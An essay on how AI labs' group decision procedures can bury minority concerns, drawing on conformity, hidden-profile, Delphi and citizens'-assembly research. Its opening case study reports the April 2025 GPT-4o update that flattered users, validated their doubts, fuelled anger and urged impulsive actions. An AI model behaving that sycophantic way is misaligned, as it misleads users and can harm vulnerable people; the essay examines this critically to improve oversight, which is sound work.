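# Deliberation procedures that protect minority concerns in AI lab decisions

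## How groups come to ignore a minority concern

Companies that build large AI models make many of their decisions in groups. Teams, committees and executives combine their members' judgements into one choice about, for example, how a model should answer a question about suicide or whether a new version is ready for the public. A decision procedure is the set of rules they follow: who takes part, who speaks when, what counts as agreement, and what happens to people who disagree. A minority concern is an objection or worry held by fewer people than the prevailing view. The minority is often wrong, and a procedure that protects its concern need not let it win. The procedure must make the group examine the concern before deciding and allow the concern to change the outcome. Since the 1950s, social psychologists have studied how groups fail to do this, mostly using students and tasks unrelated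 to AI. There is little public evidence about AI labs, but one case is fairly well documented.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model had become sycophantic. Its answers flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which the company is unusually frank about how it decided to release the update.

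Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions to measure the model's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but were mostly concerned with malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and the company looked at their ratings and usage. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which was informally called a "vibe check". The automated results were generally good and the A/B users liked the new version, but some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, so it had to choose between the good test results and a concern that nobody had measured. It decided to launch, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

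Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a more specific warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user, and three employees said that the team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, staff had named the defect, which made the concern much harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. Both accounts agree that the testers raised concerns and their colleagues heard them, but the company followed the metrics.

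OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, if necessary on qualitative signals alone and even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes widen what counts as evidence, but the list does not name a person who must weigh the testers' objections or require anyone to answer them.

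### Two decisions: the specification and the release

A model specification is a lab's written statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. OpenAI scores a model's answers during training partly by whether they follow the Model Spec, and the staff who do hands-on testing judge models against it. A change to the text therefore affects every later model and everyone who uses one. Disagreements about the text are often about values, which test results can't resolve. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, OpenAI conceded that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". Any default will go against some users' preferences, so it matters whether anyone considered those preferences first.

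In a release review, a lab decides whether, and under what conditions, to deploy a particular model, usually against a deadline. Many of the disputes are factual, about what the model does, how often, and to whom. The release decision can contradict the lab's own specification. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec already contained an entire section against sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic model. Whoever had argued for that section prevailed when the specification was written but lost at the release, without a vote.

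### Three kinds of minority

The word "minority" covers people in quite different positions, and the GPT-4o case contains all of them.

The testers were dissenters who had used the same model as their colleagues and judged it differently. Everyone knew their view, or could have, so a rule that merely invites people to speak would have added little. Dissenters need protection against retaliation and some assurance that the decision-maker will address the substance of what they say.

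A specialist may be the only person who knows a relevant fact and yet not disagree with anyone. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the deployment process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that company researchers, together with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had surveyed more than 4,000 users in autumn 2024 and run a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may simply chat more, so the finding does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, but it was relevant to a release decision in which more frequent return visits counted in a model's favour. Freedom to object is of limited use to a specialist who is not in the meeting, or who is there but does not realise that the others lack the fact, so the group has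 to ask specialists what they know.

Some people affected by a decision have no seat in the deliberation. After a later model came out in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, which would be about 560,000 people. The figure does not show that a chatbot caused harm, and clinicians told a newspaper that the group at risk may be far larger. At that rate, an A/B test of 10,000 users would include about seven such people. Their ratings would barely change the average, and some of them might well have rated a flattering answer highly. Small affected groups therefore need separate measurement and someone with the standing to speak for them.

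### Conformity and silence

People conform when they shift their stated judgement towards that of the group around them. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the classic experiments. Seven to nine male students said aloud, one after another, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of them were working with the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials, these helpers all gave the same wrong answer, and the one real subject, who sat near the end of the row, answered after hearing them. People who judge such lines alone err less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 subjects under pressure went along with the wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of cases. About a quarter of them never did so, and a few nearly always did.

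Asch then varied the number of people who opposed the subject. Subjects made errors on 3.6 per cent of trials against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Adding more opponents, up to 15, made little further difference. Unanimity mattered much more than size. When one other person gave the correct answer, the subject's errors fell to a quarter of their former level. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when a dissenter gave an answer even more wrong than the majority's. But if the ally joined the majority halfway through, the subject then yielded about as often as people who had never had an ally. This suggests that in a review meeting, a second objector makes more difference than any later one.

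In interviews afterwards, some subjects said they had concluded that they must be wrong. Others had suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a problem for any lab that hopes to check its procedure by asking participants whether they felt under pressure.

Asch's effect has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 subjects and found an error rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average error rate of 25 per cent. On political statements, which have no measurably right answer, they found a conformity rate of 38 per cent. The research on incentives is contradictory. In one small experiment they discuss, payment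 roughly halved conformity on an easy task but raised it on a difficult one. Judging whether a model is fit for release is difficult, so high stakes alone may not make reviewers independent. Asch's results may not carry over directly to colleagues, because his subjects were among strangers and could not discuss the lines. Colleagues can give reasons, which should weaken conformity, but they also have careers to think of, which should strengthen it.

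Asch's subjects had to give an answer, but people in an ordinary meeting can keep quiet, and this self-censorship leaves no trace. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an adviser to President Kennedy, opposed the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in a memorandum and then stayed largely silent in the meetings that approved it. Those meetings lacked what is usually called psychological safety, the members' shared belief that they will not be punished or humiliated for speaking up. People can also learn to hold back without outright fear. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by Mojzisch and colleagues in which people rated a partner more highly when the partner mentioned information that confirmed the rater's own preference. Partners who received this approval then offered more information of the same kind. Members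 of a friendly group can thus teach one another not to bring bad news.

### Facts that only one member holds

A group can miss what one of its members knows even if nobody conforms or is afraid to speak up. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, decision tasks in which the group can identify the best option only if members share facts that each of them holds alone.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three fictitious candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight attractive attributes, while B and C had four each. When every member read the full profiles, 83 per cent of the groups chose A. In other groups, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, though the four members together still had all the information. Only 18 per cent of these groups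 chose A, even though the instructions had warned members that their information might differ. In one version of the task, discussion raised the share of individuals who preferred B, a weaker candidate, from 61 to 75 per cent.

Stasser and Titus explain this with a model of biased sampling. Members never mention everything they know, and a fact enters the discussion only if at least one person recalls it and brings it up. If each holder of a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the group hears a fact with n holders is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.3, for example, a fact that all four members know comes up 76 per cent of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. Members also tend to recall and advance whatever favours the option they already prefer, which biases the discussion further. The seven groups that found A with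 divided information all started with at least two members who favoured A, which resembles the effect of an ally in Asch's experiments.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. As *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* notes, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Nicholson and colleagues report that decision quality correlated at r = .56 with how much of the unique information a group pooled, and at r = .25 with the share of the discussion spent on that information. Mentioning a fact that only one member knows seems to matter more than discussing it at length, although these correlations cannot prove that pooling caused the better decisions.

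Groups can make this mistake even when their members care about the outcome and want the same thing. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave students in each group the same preferences and paid them for good choices, but most of the time they still picked the inferior option. The problem is not confined to students. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on paediatric heart teams, reports that clinical teams reached significantly more wrong diagnoses on cases with a hidden profile than on control cases. Handing the discussion to machines may not solve the problem either. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) found consistent failures when groups of language models attempted such tasks, and turned 65 of the tasks into a benchmark.

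Pooling information also has limits. Faulmüller and colleagues (summarised by Nicholson and colleagues) calculated that almost half of groups would fail even if their members exchanged every fact, because people discount information that contradicts a preference they have already formed. A group can therefore hear a specialist out without changing its view. Dissent within the group helps in some experiments, but a specialist who is the only one with a particular fact may not know that there is anything to dissent from.

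### Consultation without influence

A group can also collect a concern carefully without letting it affect the decision. Tokenism means including or consulting people without giving them a real chance to change the decision. The classic account is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which drew on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. Arnstein arranged participation on eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. Informing, consultation and placation count as tokenism, because officials listen but remain free to do as they please. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give participants actual power. Arnstein put attitude surveys under consultation, and a thumbs-up button seems to belong there too.

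The ladder tends to suggest that a higher rung is always better, which is doubtful for a release review, since few people would want a popular vote on whether a model can help build a biological weapon. It is more useful as a reminder to judge a role by its powers and not its title. By that standard, the expert testers of April 2025 were in a weak position, because a failed vibe check was one consideration among others, whereas a failed safety evaluation could block a launch. By its own account, OpenAI did consider holding the update back, so calling this outright tokenism would go too far. But the burden of proof lay entirely with the testers, who had no test to support their concerns.

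Rosabeth Moss Kanter (1977) used the word "token" in a narrower sense, for members of a social type that makes up no more than about 15 per cent of a group. Kanter studied the few saleswomen in a large American industrial company and found that they attracted constant attention. The men exaggerated the differences between the sexes, colleagues pushed the women into stereotyped roles, and people took whatever a token did as typical of all women. Kanter attributed this to how few women there were. Christine Williams (1992) later found that men in nursing and primary teaching, who were just as rare, often got ahead faster, so status evidently matters too. A lab that appoints one person to represent, say, users with mental illness should expect some of what Kanter saw. The others will treat that person's opinion as the view of a large and varied population, and the representative will suffer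 for every objection.

### What is left of groupthink

The best-known explanation for this is groupthink, Irving Janis's term for what happens when a group's wish for agreement overrides its critical examination of the options. Janis, a psychologist at Yale, developed the idea in the early 1970s from cases in American foreign policy. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, these included the unpreparedness at Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the Korean and Vietnam wars and the Bay of Pigs. In Janis's model, a close-knit group begins to seek agreement for its own sake when it is cut off from outside advice, has a leader who makes his preference known and faces a stressful threat. The group then develops symptoms of groupthink, considers too few options and ignores warnings, and its decision turns out badly. *Group think* lists eight symptoms: members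 feel invulnerable, rationalise warnings away, take their own morality for granted, stereotype their opponents, put pressure on doubters, censor themselves and mistake silence for unanimity, and some become self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

Managers have long recognised their own meetings in Janis's list of symptoms, but his causal theory has done less well. He started mainly from known disasters and looked back for symptoms, a method that cannot show how often the same symptoms precede a success. Laboratory tests have supported some parts of the model and contradicted others. Matie Flowers (1977) found that groups with a directive leader proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, as Janis would predict, but that cohesion made no difference. In an experiment by Carrie Leana (1985), directive leaders again narrowed the discussion,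 but members of close-knit groups censored themselves less than members of loose ones, contrary to the theory. *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, also describes the earlier experimental support as weak. Their own groups made poor decisions when the experimenters combined cohesion with a threat to members' self-esteem, which they interpret as a group protecting its self-image. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed historical cases and experiments and credited the theory chiefly with heuristic value.

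The GPT-4o launch does not fit the full groupthink model very well. The testers' doubts were known, so nobody had an illusion of unanimity, and the group relied heavily on outside information about what users in the A/B tests appeared to want. Loosening the ties between colleagues to prevent groupthink would be based on the weakest part of the theory, and Leana's evidence suggests it might increase self-censorship. The finding about leaders is better supported, and a lab can apply it easily by having whoever chairs a review withhold their preference until the others have given theirs.

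## Collecting judgments before discussion

A chair who withholds a preference removes one source of pressure, but the first member to speak can still steer the discussion. Some procedures therefore have all members write down their views before anyone talks. The best known are the nominal group technique, which produces a ranked list of ideas, and the Delphi method, in which the members never meet. The IDEA protocol is a newer variant of Delphi for estimating quantities.

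### The nominal group technique, step by step

The management researchers Delbecq and Van de Ven proposed the technique in 1971 as a better way to run committees. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Sanderson and colleagues, 1998), a review for Britain's National Health Service, describes the steps. Each step prevents a different way of losing a concern.

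Members begin by silently writing down their ideas. Unlike Asch's subjects, they have not yet heard any answers to conform to. Writing also makes it harder to leave the thinking to colleagues. The sheet should ask for relevant facts as well as worries, because a specialist who disagrees with nobody may have facts to share but no objection to write down.

In the round robin, the facilitator takes one idea from each person in turn, writes it where everyone can see it, and continues until no one has any left. This limits talkative members to one item per turn and lets quiet members speak without having to interrupt. But the round robin is not anonymous, so a member who fears the reaction can choose not to read out an awkward item. The facilitator can avoid this by collecting the sheets and reading them out. If the facilitator also notes how many people wrote the same thing, a member who expected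 to be alone in objecting may learn that someone else agrees.

The group then clarifies each idea in turn. Delbecq and Van de Ven had noticed that people in ordinary meetings focus on an idea that comes up early and neglect the rest. Discussing the ideas in a fixed order ensures that each gets some attention, but the attention may be negative. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, reports that even slight negativity can significantly change the final vote. A facilitator should therefore limit this step to what each idea means and what evidence there is for it.

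Finally, the members rank the ideas privately and the facilitator adds up the results. Privacy again keeps members from influencing one another, since, as Murphy and colleagues note, the order in which people vote in an open ballot can affect the outcome. But adding up the rankings can obscure a concern that the first three steps revealed.

### Production blocking

Most of the experimental support for silent writing comes from research on brainstorming. Alex Osborn, who popularised the method, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this, researchers compare a real group with a "nominal" group of the same number of people working separately. They pool the separate lists and count each idea once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. The nominal groups did better in 18, and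 the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe ran experiments to find out why. In the first, 48 German school students spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers, either alone or in groups of four. When the students expected the experimenters to assess them individually, four students working alone produced a combined average of 84 different ideas, while a real group produced 32. The average quality was about the same, so the students working alone also had more good ideas, 13 against 3. Making members of real groups individually accountable closed only a small part of the gap, which suggests that laziness was not the main problem.

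The decisive experiment used 60 psychology students, who were asked for ideas on how to reduce unemployment. Some sat alone in separate rooms, where lights showed when another member of their group was talking, and they could speak into a microphone only when no light was on. The average number of ideas per four people was as follows.

| Condition | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Real group around a table | 56 |
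| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights on but no need to wait | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | 106 |

Waiting for a turn thus reduced the number of ideas by about half, even when people could not hear what the others said. Diehl and Stroebe call this production blocking. Each condition had only three groups, but the gap is very large. Lack of time does not explain it, since talk filled only 73 per cent of the session in the real groups. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later proposed that the delay between having an idea and voicing it interferes with thinking of the next one. They simulated such delays for individuals at computer terminals.

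Fear of being judged also reduces how many ideas people produce. In another of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, people working alone produced between 37 and 56 per cent fewer ideas, depending on the topic, when they believed that judges or fellow students would evaluate them. A 1991 meta-analysis confirmed that real groups lose both quantity and quality, with greater losses in larger groups, when an experimenter was in the room, and when people spoke their ideas onto tape instead of writing them down. That pattern fitted social pressure better than blocking, though Stroebe and Diehl disputed this conclusion. A lab does not need to settle the argument, because private writing removes the wait, and keeping the sheets anonymous, even from the head of the department, removes much of the fear.

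### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to forecast new technologies. An organiser sends participants a questionnaire, then sends each of them a summary of everyone's answers and a copy of their own, which they may revise. After one or more further rounds, the organiser combines the final answers statistically. The method can include many people in different places, and they need not know who holds which view. However, they cannot question one another, and Murphy and colleagues record the criticism that this makes it harder to find out why people disagree.

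The IDEA protocol (for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) restores some of that discussion. Participants study a factual question and privately give a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names and invites them to compare evidence and sort out different readings of the question. They then make a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the results without requiring participants to agree.

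Participants choose their own confidence levels, so the facilitator converts their intervals to a common level, usually 80 per cent. For a best estimate b, a lower bound l and a confidence of c per cent, the new lower bound is b − (b − l) × 80/c. For example, a best estimate of 10 with a lower bound of 4 and 60 per cent confidence gives a new lower bound of 2. The facilitator adjusts the upper bound in the same way, and participants can correct either bound in the second round.

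Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the future density of a destructive starfish. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, which worked by teleconference and email over five weeks. Fifty-eight people stayed for the second round, and the researchers could check the answers to 13 of the 14 questions. Of the 44 people who revised a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The group averages improved less. When a group's estimate changed, it moved closer to the truth on a median of 52 per cent of questions, barely better than chance. The groups' 80 per cent intervals contained the truth 69 per cent of the time in the first round and 77 per cent in the second. The study had no control group, so a second look without discussion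 might have improved the estimates as much.

Participants also did not rush to agree, and typically changed only three of their best estimates. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so a lone specialist's estimate deserves consideration but not automatic deference.

Researchers have since used the protocol on questions closer to those a lab faces. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) uses it to predict whether published social science findings would replicate, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* (2022) proposes that journals review papers in a similar way. For *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security, Artificial Intelligence, and Human Performance Enhancement* (2025), 33 participants from eight countries scored emerging issues anonymously before and after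 discussing them. Members of a release review could estimate how many of 100,000 conversations with users in crisis would contain a harmful answer, and later compare their estimates with what happened. The protocol is much less useful for a dispute about a model specification, where people may agree on every number and still disagree about what the model should say.

### More ideas, but better decisions?

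The best-known comparison of these methods is an experiment that Van de Ven and Delbecq published in 1974. They had nominal, Delphi and ordinary interacting groups write a job description for dormitory counsellors, and ran the Delphi rounds by post. Boje and Murnighan (1978), in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, report that the Delphi groups produced much richer descriptions than the interacting groups, and that there was little difference between Delphi and nominal groups in the number of suggestions. The experiment is good evidence that a written stage draws out more suggestions, which is useful for minority concerns. It doesn't show whether the group then makes better decisions, because a job description has no correct answer.

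The evidence here is thinner and rather mixed. Murphy and colleagues counted nine studies as comparing the accuracy of Delphi with that of informal groups, although one of them, by Van de Ven and Delbecq, did not actually measure accuracy. Delphi did better in four studies, including that one, no better in three and worse in one. In the ninth, it helped groups of six but not groups of three. On forecasts and probabilities, the tasks most like a release review, Delphi beat informal groups in only one study out of four. A later systematic review was more favourable. In it, Delphi beat interacting groups five times, lost once and tied twice. Most direct comparisons between Delphi and the nominal group technique show no difference.

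Boje and Murnighan's own experiment had the most discouraging results. They put 324 students into groups of three, seven or eleven and gave them problems such as estimating the diameter of Jupiter. Each group made three rounds of estimates. Between rounds, the nominal groups held discussions and the Delphi groups used written notes. The averaged estimates of people who had worked alone were as accurate as the Delphi groups' estimates and significantly more accurate than the nominal groups'. Members grew more confident with each round but no more accurate. The nominal groups did worst, yet their members liked their method best. Kramer and colleagues likewise found that nominal and brainstorming groups were more satisfied than untrained groups but made decisions of the same quality.

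The participants were students, and often none of them held crucial private information about the problem, so the results may understate how much the methods can help a group of specialists. The results still suggest that a lab should use the written stage mainly to find concerns, and should not treat reviewers' satisfaction or growing confidence as evidence that the decision is right.

### How a ranking buries a concern

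Suppose nine reviewers have listed six concerns about a new model. Each reviewer gives 3 points to the most serious concern, 2 to the next and 1 to the third, for a total of 54 points. Two of the reviewers are clinicians, and both give 3 points to the risk that the model reinforces delusions. The other seven have never seen conversations where this happens, and none of them gives that risk any points. The result could look like this.

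| Concern | First choices | Second choices | Third choices | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents references | 3 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Reveals private data | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Is weak in smaller languages | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Gives overlong answers | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Reinforces delusions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The clinicians' concern comes last, below even two concerns that nobody considers the most serious, one of them about the length of the answers. This happened even though nobody behaved badly. The reviewers wrote in silence, everyone had a turn and the ballot was secret.

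This scoring puts concerns known only to a few specialists at a disadvantage. With n reviewers and m concerns, the average score is 6n/m, which is 9 points here. A concern that k people rank first and nobody else ranks gets 3k points, so it falls below the average whenever k is smaller than 2n/m. In this example, three specialists must rank such a concern first for it to reach the average. A different voting formula would change the threshold, but any total would still combine how serious a concern is with how many people know about it.

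A simple repair is to keep using the ranking to set the agenda, but require the decision-maker to answer any concern that someone ranks first, whatever its total. In the example, this protects four concerns, including the clinicians', and leaves the other two to the ordinary ranking. The added work is limited because nine reviewers can require at most nine answers. A reviewer could use their first choice on something trivial, but would then lose the chance to protect another concern. The rule does not protect a concern that several people rank second and nobody ranks first. A specialist with two grave worries can also protect only one of them, though a lab could allow such a person a second protected choice. The answer need not concede the point, and the rules on required replies should set its form.

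### Anonymous authors and lonely estimates

Anonymity protects people only if several of them could have written the same thing. If only one reviewer ran the tests on conversations about self-harm, an unsigned note describing the results identifies that reviewer. An AI system that rewrites and relays objections does not help, because the content still reveals the author. Removing the telling details would hide the author better, but it would also remove the evidence and leave the sort of vague unease that OpenAI overrode in April 2025. Where possible, the facilitator can have a second person repeat the test, so that two people know the results. Otherwise the specialist has to speak openly, and the lab must protect them from retaliation.

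Anonymity also hides who has relevant knowledge. Boje and Murnighan noticed that participants tried to signal expertise by mentioning an astronomy course or a job handling money in a bank, and suspected that such remarks raised the others' confidence even when the information was wrong. Asking for the evidence behind an estimate is safer than asking for the estimator's credentials.

Repeated averaging can mislead a group even if nobody guesses who gave which estimate. Suppose eight reviewers think that a model will seriously mislead 1 user in 10,000, and a specialist who has read the transcripts says 50. The organiser circulates the mean, 6.4, without any reasons. The specialist, worried about looking foolish, comes down to 10, the others go up to 2, and the new mean is 2.9. Nobody has learned anything, but the estimates are closer together, which looks like progress. If the specialist was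 right, the group has moved away from the truth. The median would be no better, because it would have been 1 in the first round whether the specialist had written 50 or 5,000.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds tend to bring individual judgements closer together, but that it is unclear whether the group becomes more accurate. They advise organisers to circulate reasons as well as averages and to publish the spread of opinion, and they warn that leaving out people with extreme views can markedly change the result. Some outliers are mistakes. In the reef study, one participant put the density of starfish at 60, then corrected it to 0.6 after looking at the data again. The true figure was 0.14. The facilitator had asked people with low and high estimates to explain their reasoning, and the facilitator of a release review can do the same before averaging the judgements. If the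 specialist with the transcripts still says 50 after that exchange, the report to the decision-maker should give that figure and the reasons for it next to the group's average.

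## Choosing and running a mini-public

A written round collects concerns only from the people the organiser invites. In a lab these are mostly staff and outside specialists, who may have little in common with the users affected by the decision. A mini-public brings in ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble a population, who study and discuss an issue before giving their view. *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) reports that such forums have helped shape Danish rules on genetically modified food and a proposal for electoral reform in British Columbia. Mini-publics suit a model specification better than a release review, which may last only days and depend on confidential test results.

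### From invitation to recommendation

Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly by a two-stage lottery. They write to a large random sample of residents and ask who is willing to attend. They then use a stratified lottery to draw a panel from the volunteers that matches the population on traits such as age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. The members receive briefing material that sets out the main positions, and they question experts with different views. Facilitators lead small-group discussions and make sure that quiet members get a turn. Finally, the whole assembly agrees or votes on recommendations and sends a report to the body that commissioned it.

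In autumn 2026, about 65 Brussels residents are discussing responsible digital technology in a citizens' assembly and will send recommendations to the regional government (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). A separate committee, which includes specialists in AI and public participation, monitors the quality of the content and the process.

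In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people fill in a private questionnaire and read balanced briefing material. They then alternate between moderated small groups and sessions with a panel of experts, and finally answer the questionnaire again. They do not have to reach a joint verdict. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues examines America in One Room, a deliberative poll in which more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. According to Political Science Now's *Partisan polarization is alive and well but is it insurmountable*, participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 on arrival, and each small group had to agree on questions for the experts. A control group stayed at home and answered the same questions, so the researchers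 could separate the effect of the event from that of the week's news.

Members of an assembly can add a recommendation that nobody had thought of, but they have to agree on a common text, and a lone objector may give way. A poll records everyone's private opinion, including the objector's, but only on proposals that somebody else has written, so the results omit any minority concern that the questionnaire left out.

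A lottery does not produce a fully random panel, because people can decline. For a 2012 experiment on immigration, Finnish researchers wrote to 12,000 adults around Turku, and 4,681 replied. The researchers sent a second survey to 2,601 people with clear views for or against immigration, of whom 805 volunteered. They invited 366 of the volunteers, and 207 came. Of the invited opponents of immigration, 86 came and 97 stayed away. Those who stayed away were significantly more hostile to immigration than those who came. The researchers had balanced their invitations by age and gender, but that could not correct for a difference in attitude. A lab would probably have the same trouble recruiting users who distrust it. It could ask about trust in the first letter and use the answers to balance the panel.

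### What a lottery leaves out

If a group makes up a share p of the population and the organisers draw n people at random, the chance that the panel includes nobody from the group is (1 − p)^n. For a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population, the chances are as follows.

| Panel size | Chance of no member | Chance of one member at most |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78% | 98% |
| 65 | 27% | 63% |
| 100 | 13% | 40% |
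| 200 | 2% | 9% |

The last column matters because Asch's subjects resisted a majority much better when they had an ally. Even two members may not be able to help each other, because if the organisers randomly assign 100 people to ten tables of ten, the two have only a 1 in 11 chance of sharing a table. Rarer groups may be missing from the panel altogether. For example, 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a random panel of 100 users would include none of them about 93 per cent of the time.

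A stratified lottery can reserve two seats for the 2 per cent group if the organisers know who belongs to it. Population registers record age but usually not mental illness. Quotas for single traits can also miss combinations. A panel may have the right number of older people and the right number of disabled people without including anyone who is both older and disabled. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) describes a policy brief that urges the European Union to account for such overlapping disadvantages when designing its assemblies.

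Oversampling means giving a small group more seats than its share of the population. With 12 of 100 seats, the 2 per cent group could have four members at each of three tables, which should spare them some of the attention that Kanter's lone saleswomen attracted. But people at the other seven tables would never meet them in the small-group sessions, so the organisers should reshuffle the tables at least once.

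Weighting can keep the extra seats from distorting the final count. Suppose 10 of the small group's 12 members oppose a proposal, along with 20 of the other 88 participants. The raw opposition is 30 per cent. To estimate what the population would think, the organisers count each of the 12 as 2/12 of a person and each of the others as 98/88, which lowers the opposition to 24 per cent. They should publish that figure together with the 83 per cent opposition within the small group, because the weighted total alone would hide how widely the group opposes the proposal.

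### Do the advantaged take over?

A seat in a mini-public does not guarantee influence. The political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Young are among the best-known critics of deliberation on this point, and Karpowitz and colleagues summarise the critics' case. A discussion that counts only logical argument favours people whose education trained them in it. If everyone must appeal to the common good, the dominant group tends to define what that is. Insisting on consensus can keep divisive subjects off the agenda. People with more education and status also speak more often in juries and public hearings.

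Defenders of deliberation have conceded much of this. Many now accept personal stories and emotion as legitimate contributions, allow members to argue from their own interests, and no longer expect everyone to agree. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, assumes that material and political inequality will persist, and works out how people who believe in deliberation should act while it does.

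If the criticism is right and advantaged members dominate, a group's average opinion should move towards the opinion those members held at the start. Researchers who run deliberative polls tested this in 21 of them, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave the researchers 2,601 combinations of group and issue. They put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for domination and two other changes that critics expect from group discussion.

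| Change | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation: opinions within the group move closer together | 59.5% | spread (standard deviation) falls by 0.013 |
| Polarisation: the group's average moves towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | 0.022 in the opposite direction |
| Domination: the group's average moves towards the advantaged members' first opinion | 44.7% to 48.5% | from 0.015 away to 0.008 towards |

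If social pressure were driving the discussions, all three shares should be well above 50 per cent. Only the share for homogenisation is above 50 per cent, and only by a tiny amount. Participants did change their minds, moving by an average of 0.20 on the scale, so fixed opinions don't explain this result. On gender, education and income taken separately, advantaged members moved slightly further towards disadvantaged members than disadvantaged members moved towards them.

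This is strong evidence that men, graduates and the well-off do not routinely win in a well-run poll, but it is much weaker evidence about very small groups. The researchers compared men with women, and split education and income at the median, so each "disadvantaged" group was about half of the participants. A group that makes up 2 per cent could lose every argument with little effect on these averages. The figures also measure only where opinions ended up, not whether the briefing material left something out. The researchers credit the results partly to the design of the polls, which ask for no joint decision, discourage shows of hands and assign people to tables at random. They did not test the effect of these features experimentally, but a lab that ends its discussion with a public vote has less reason to expect the same outcome.

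### Meeting separately first

Another answer to inequality is to let a disadvantaged group meet alone before it meets with everyone else. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge called such a meeting an enclave. She wanted people to move back and forth between enclaves, where they can work out their ideas in safety, and wider forums, where others will challenge them. For example, users with a history of psychosis might talk among themselves about what a chatbot did for them before explaining it to a panel of strangers.

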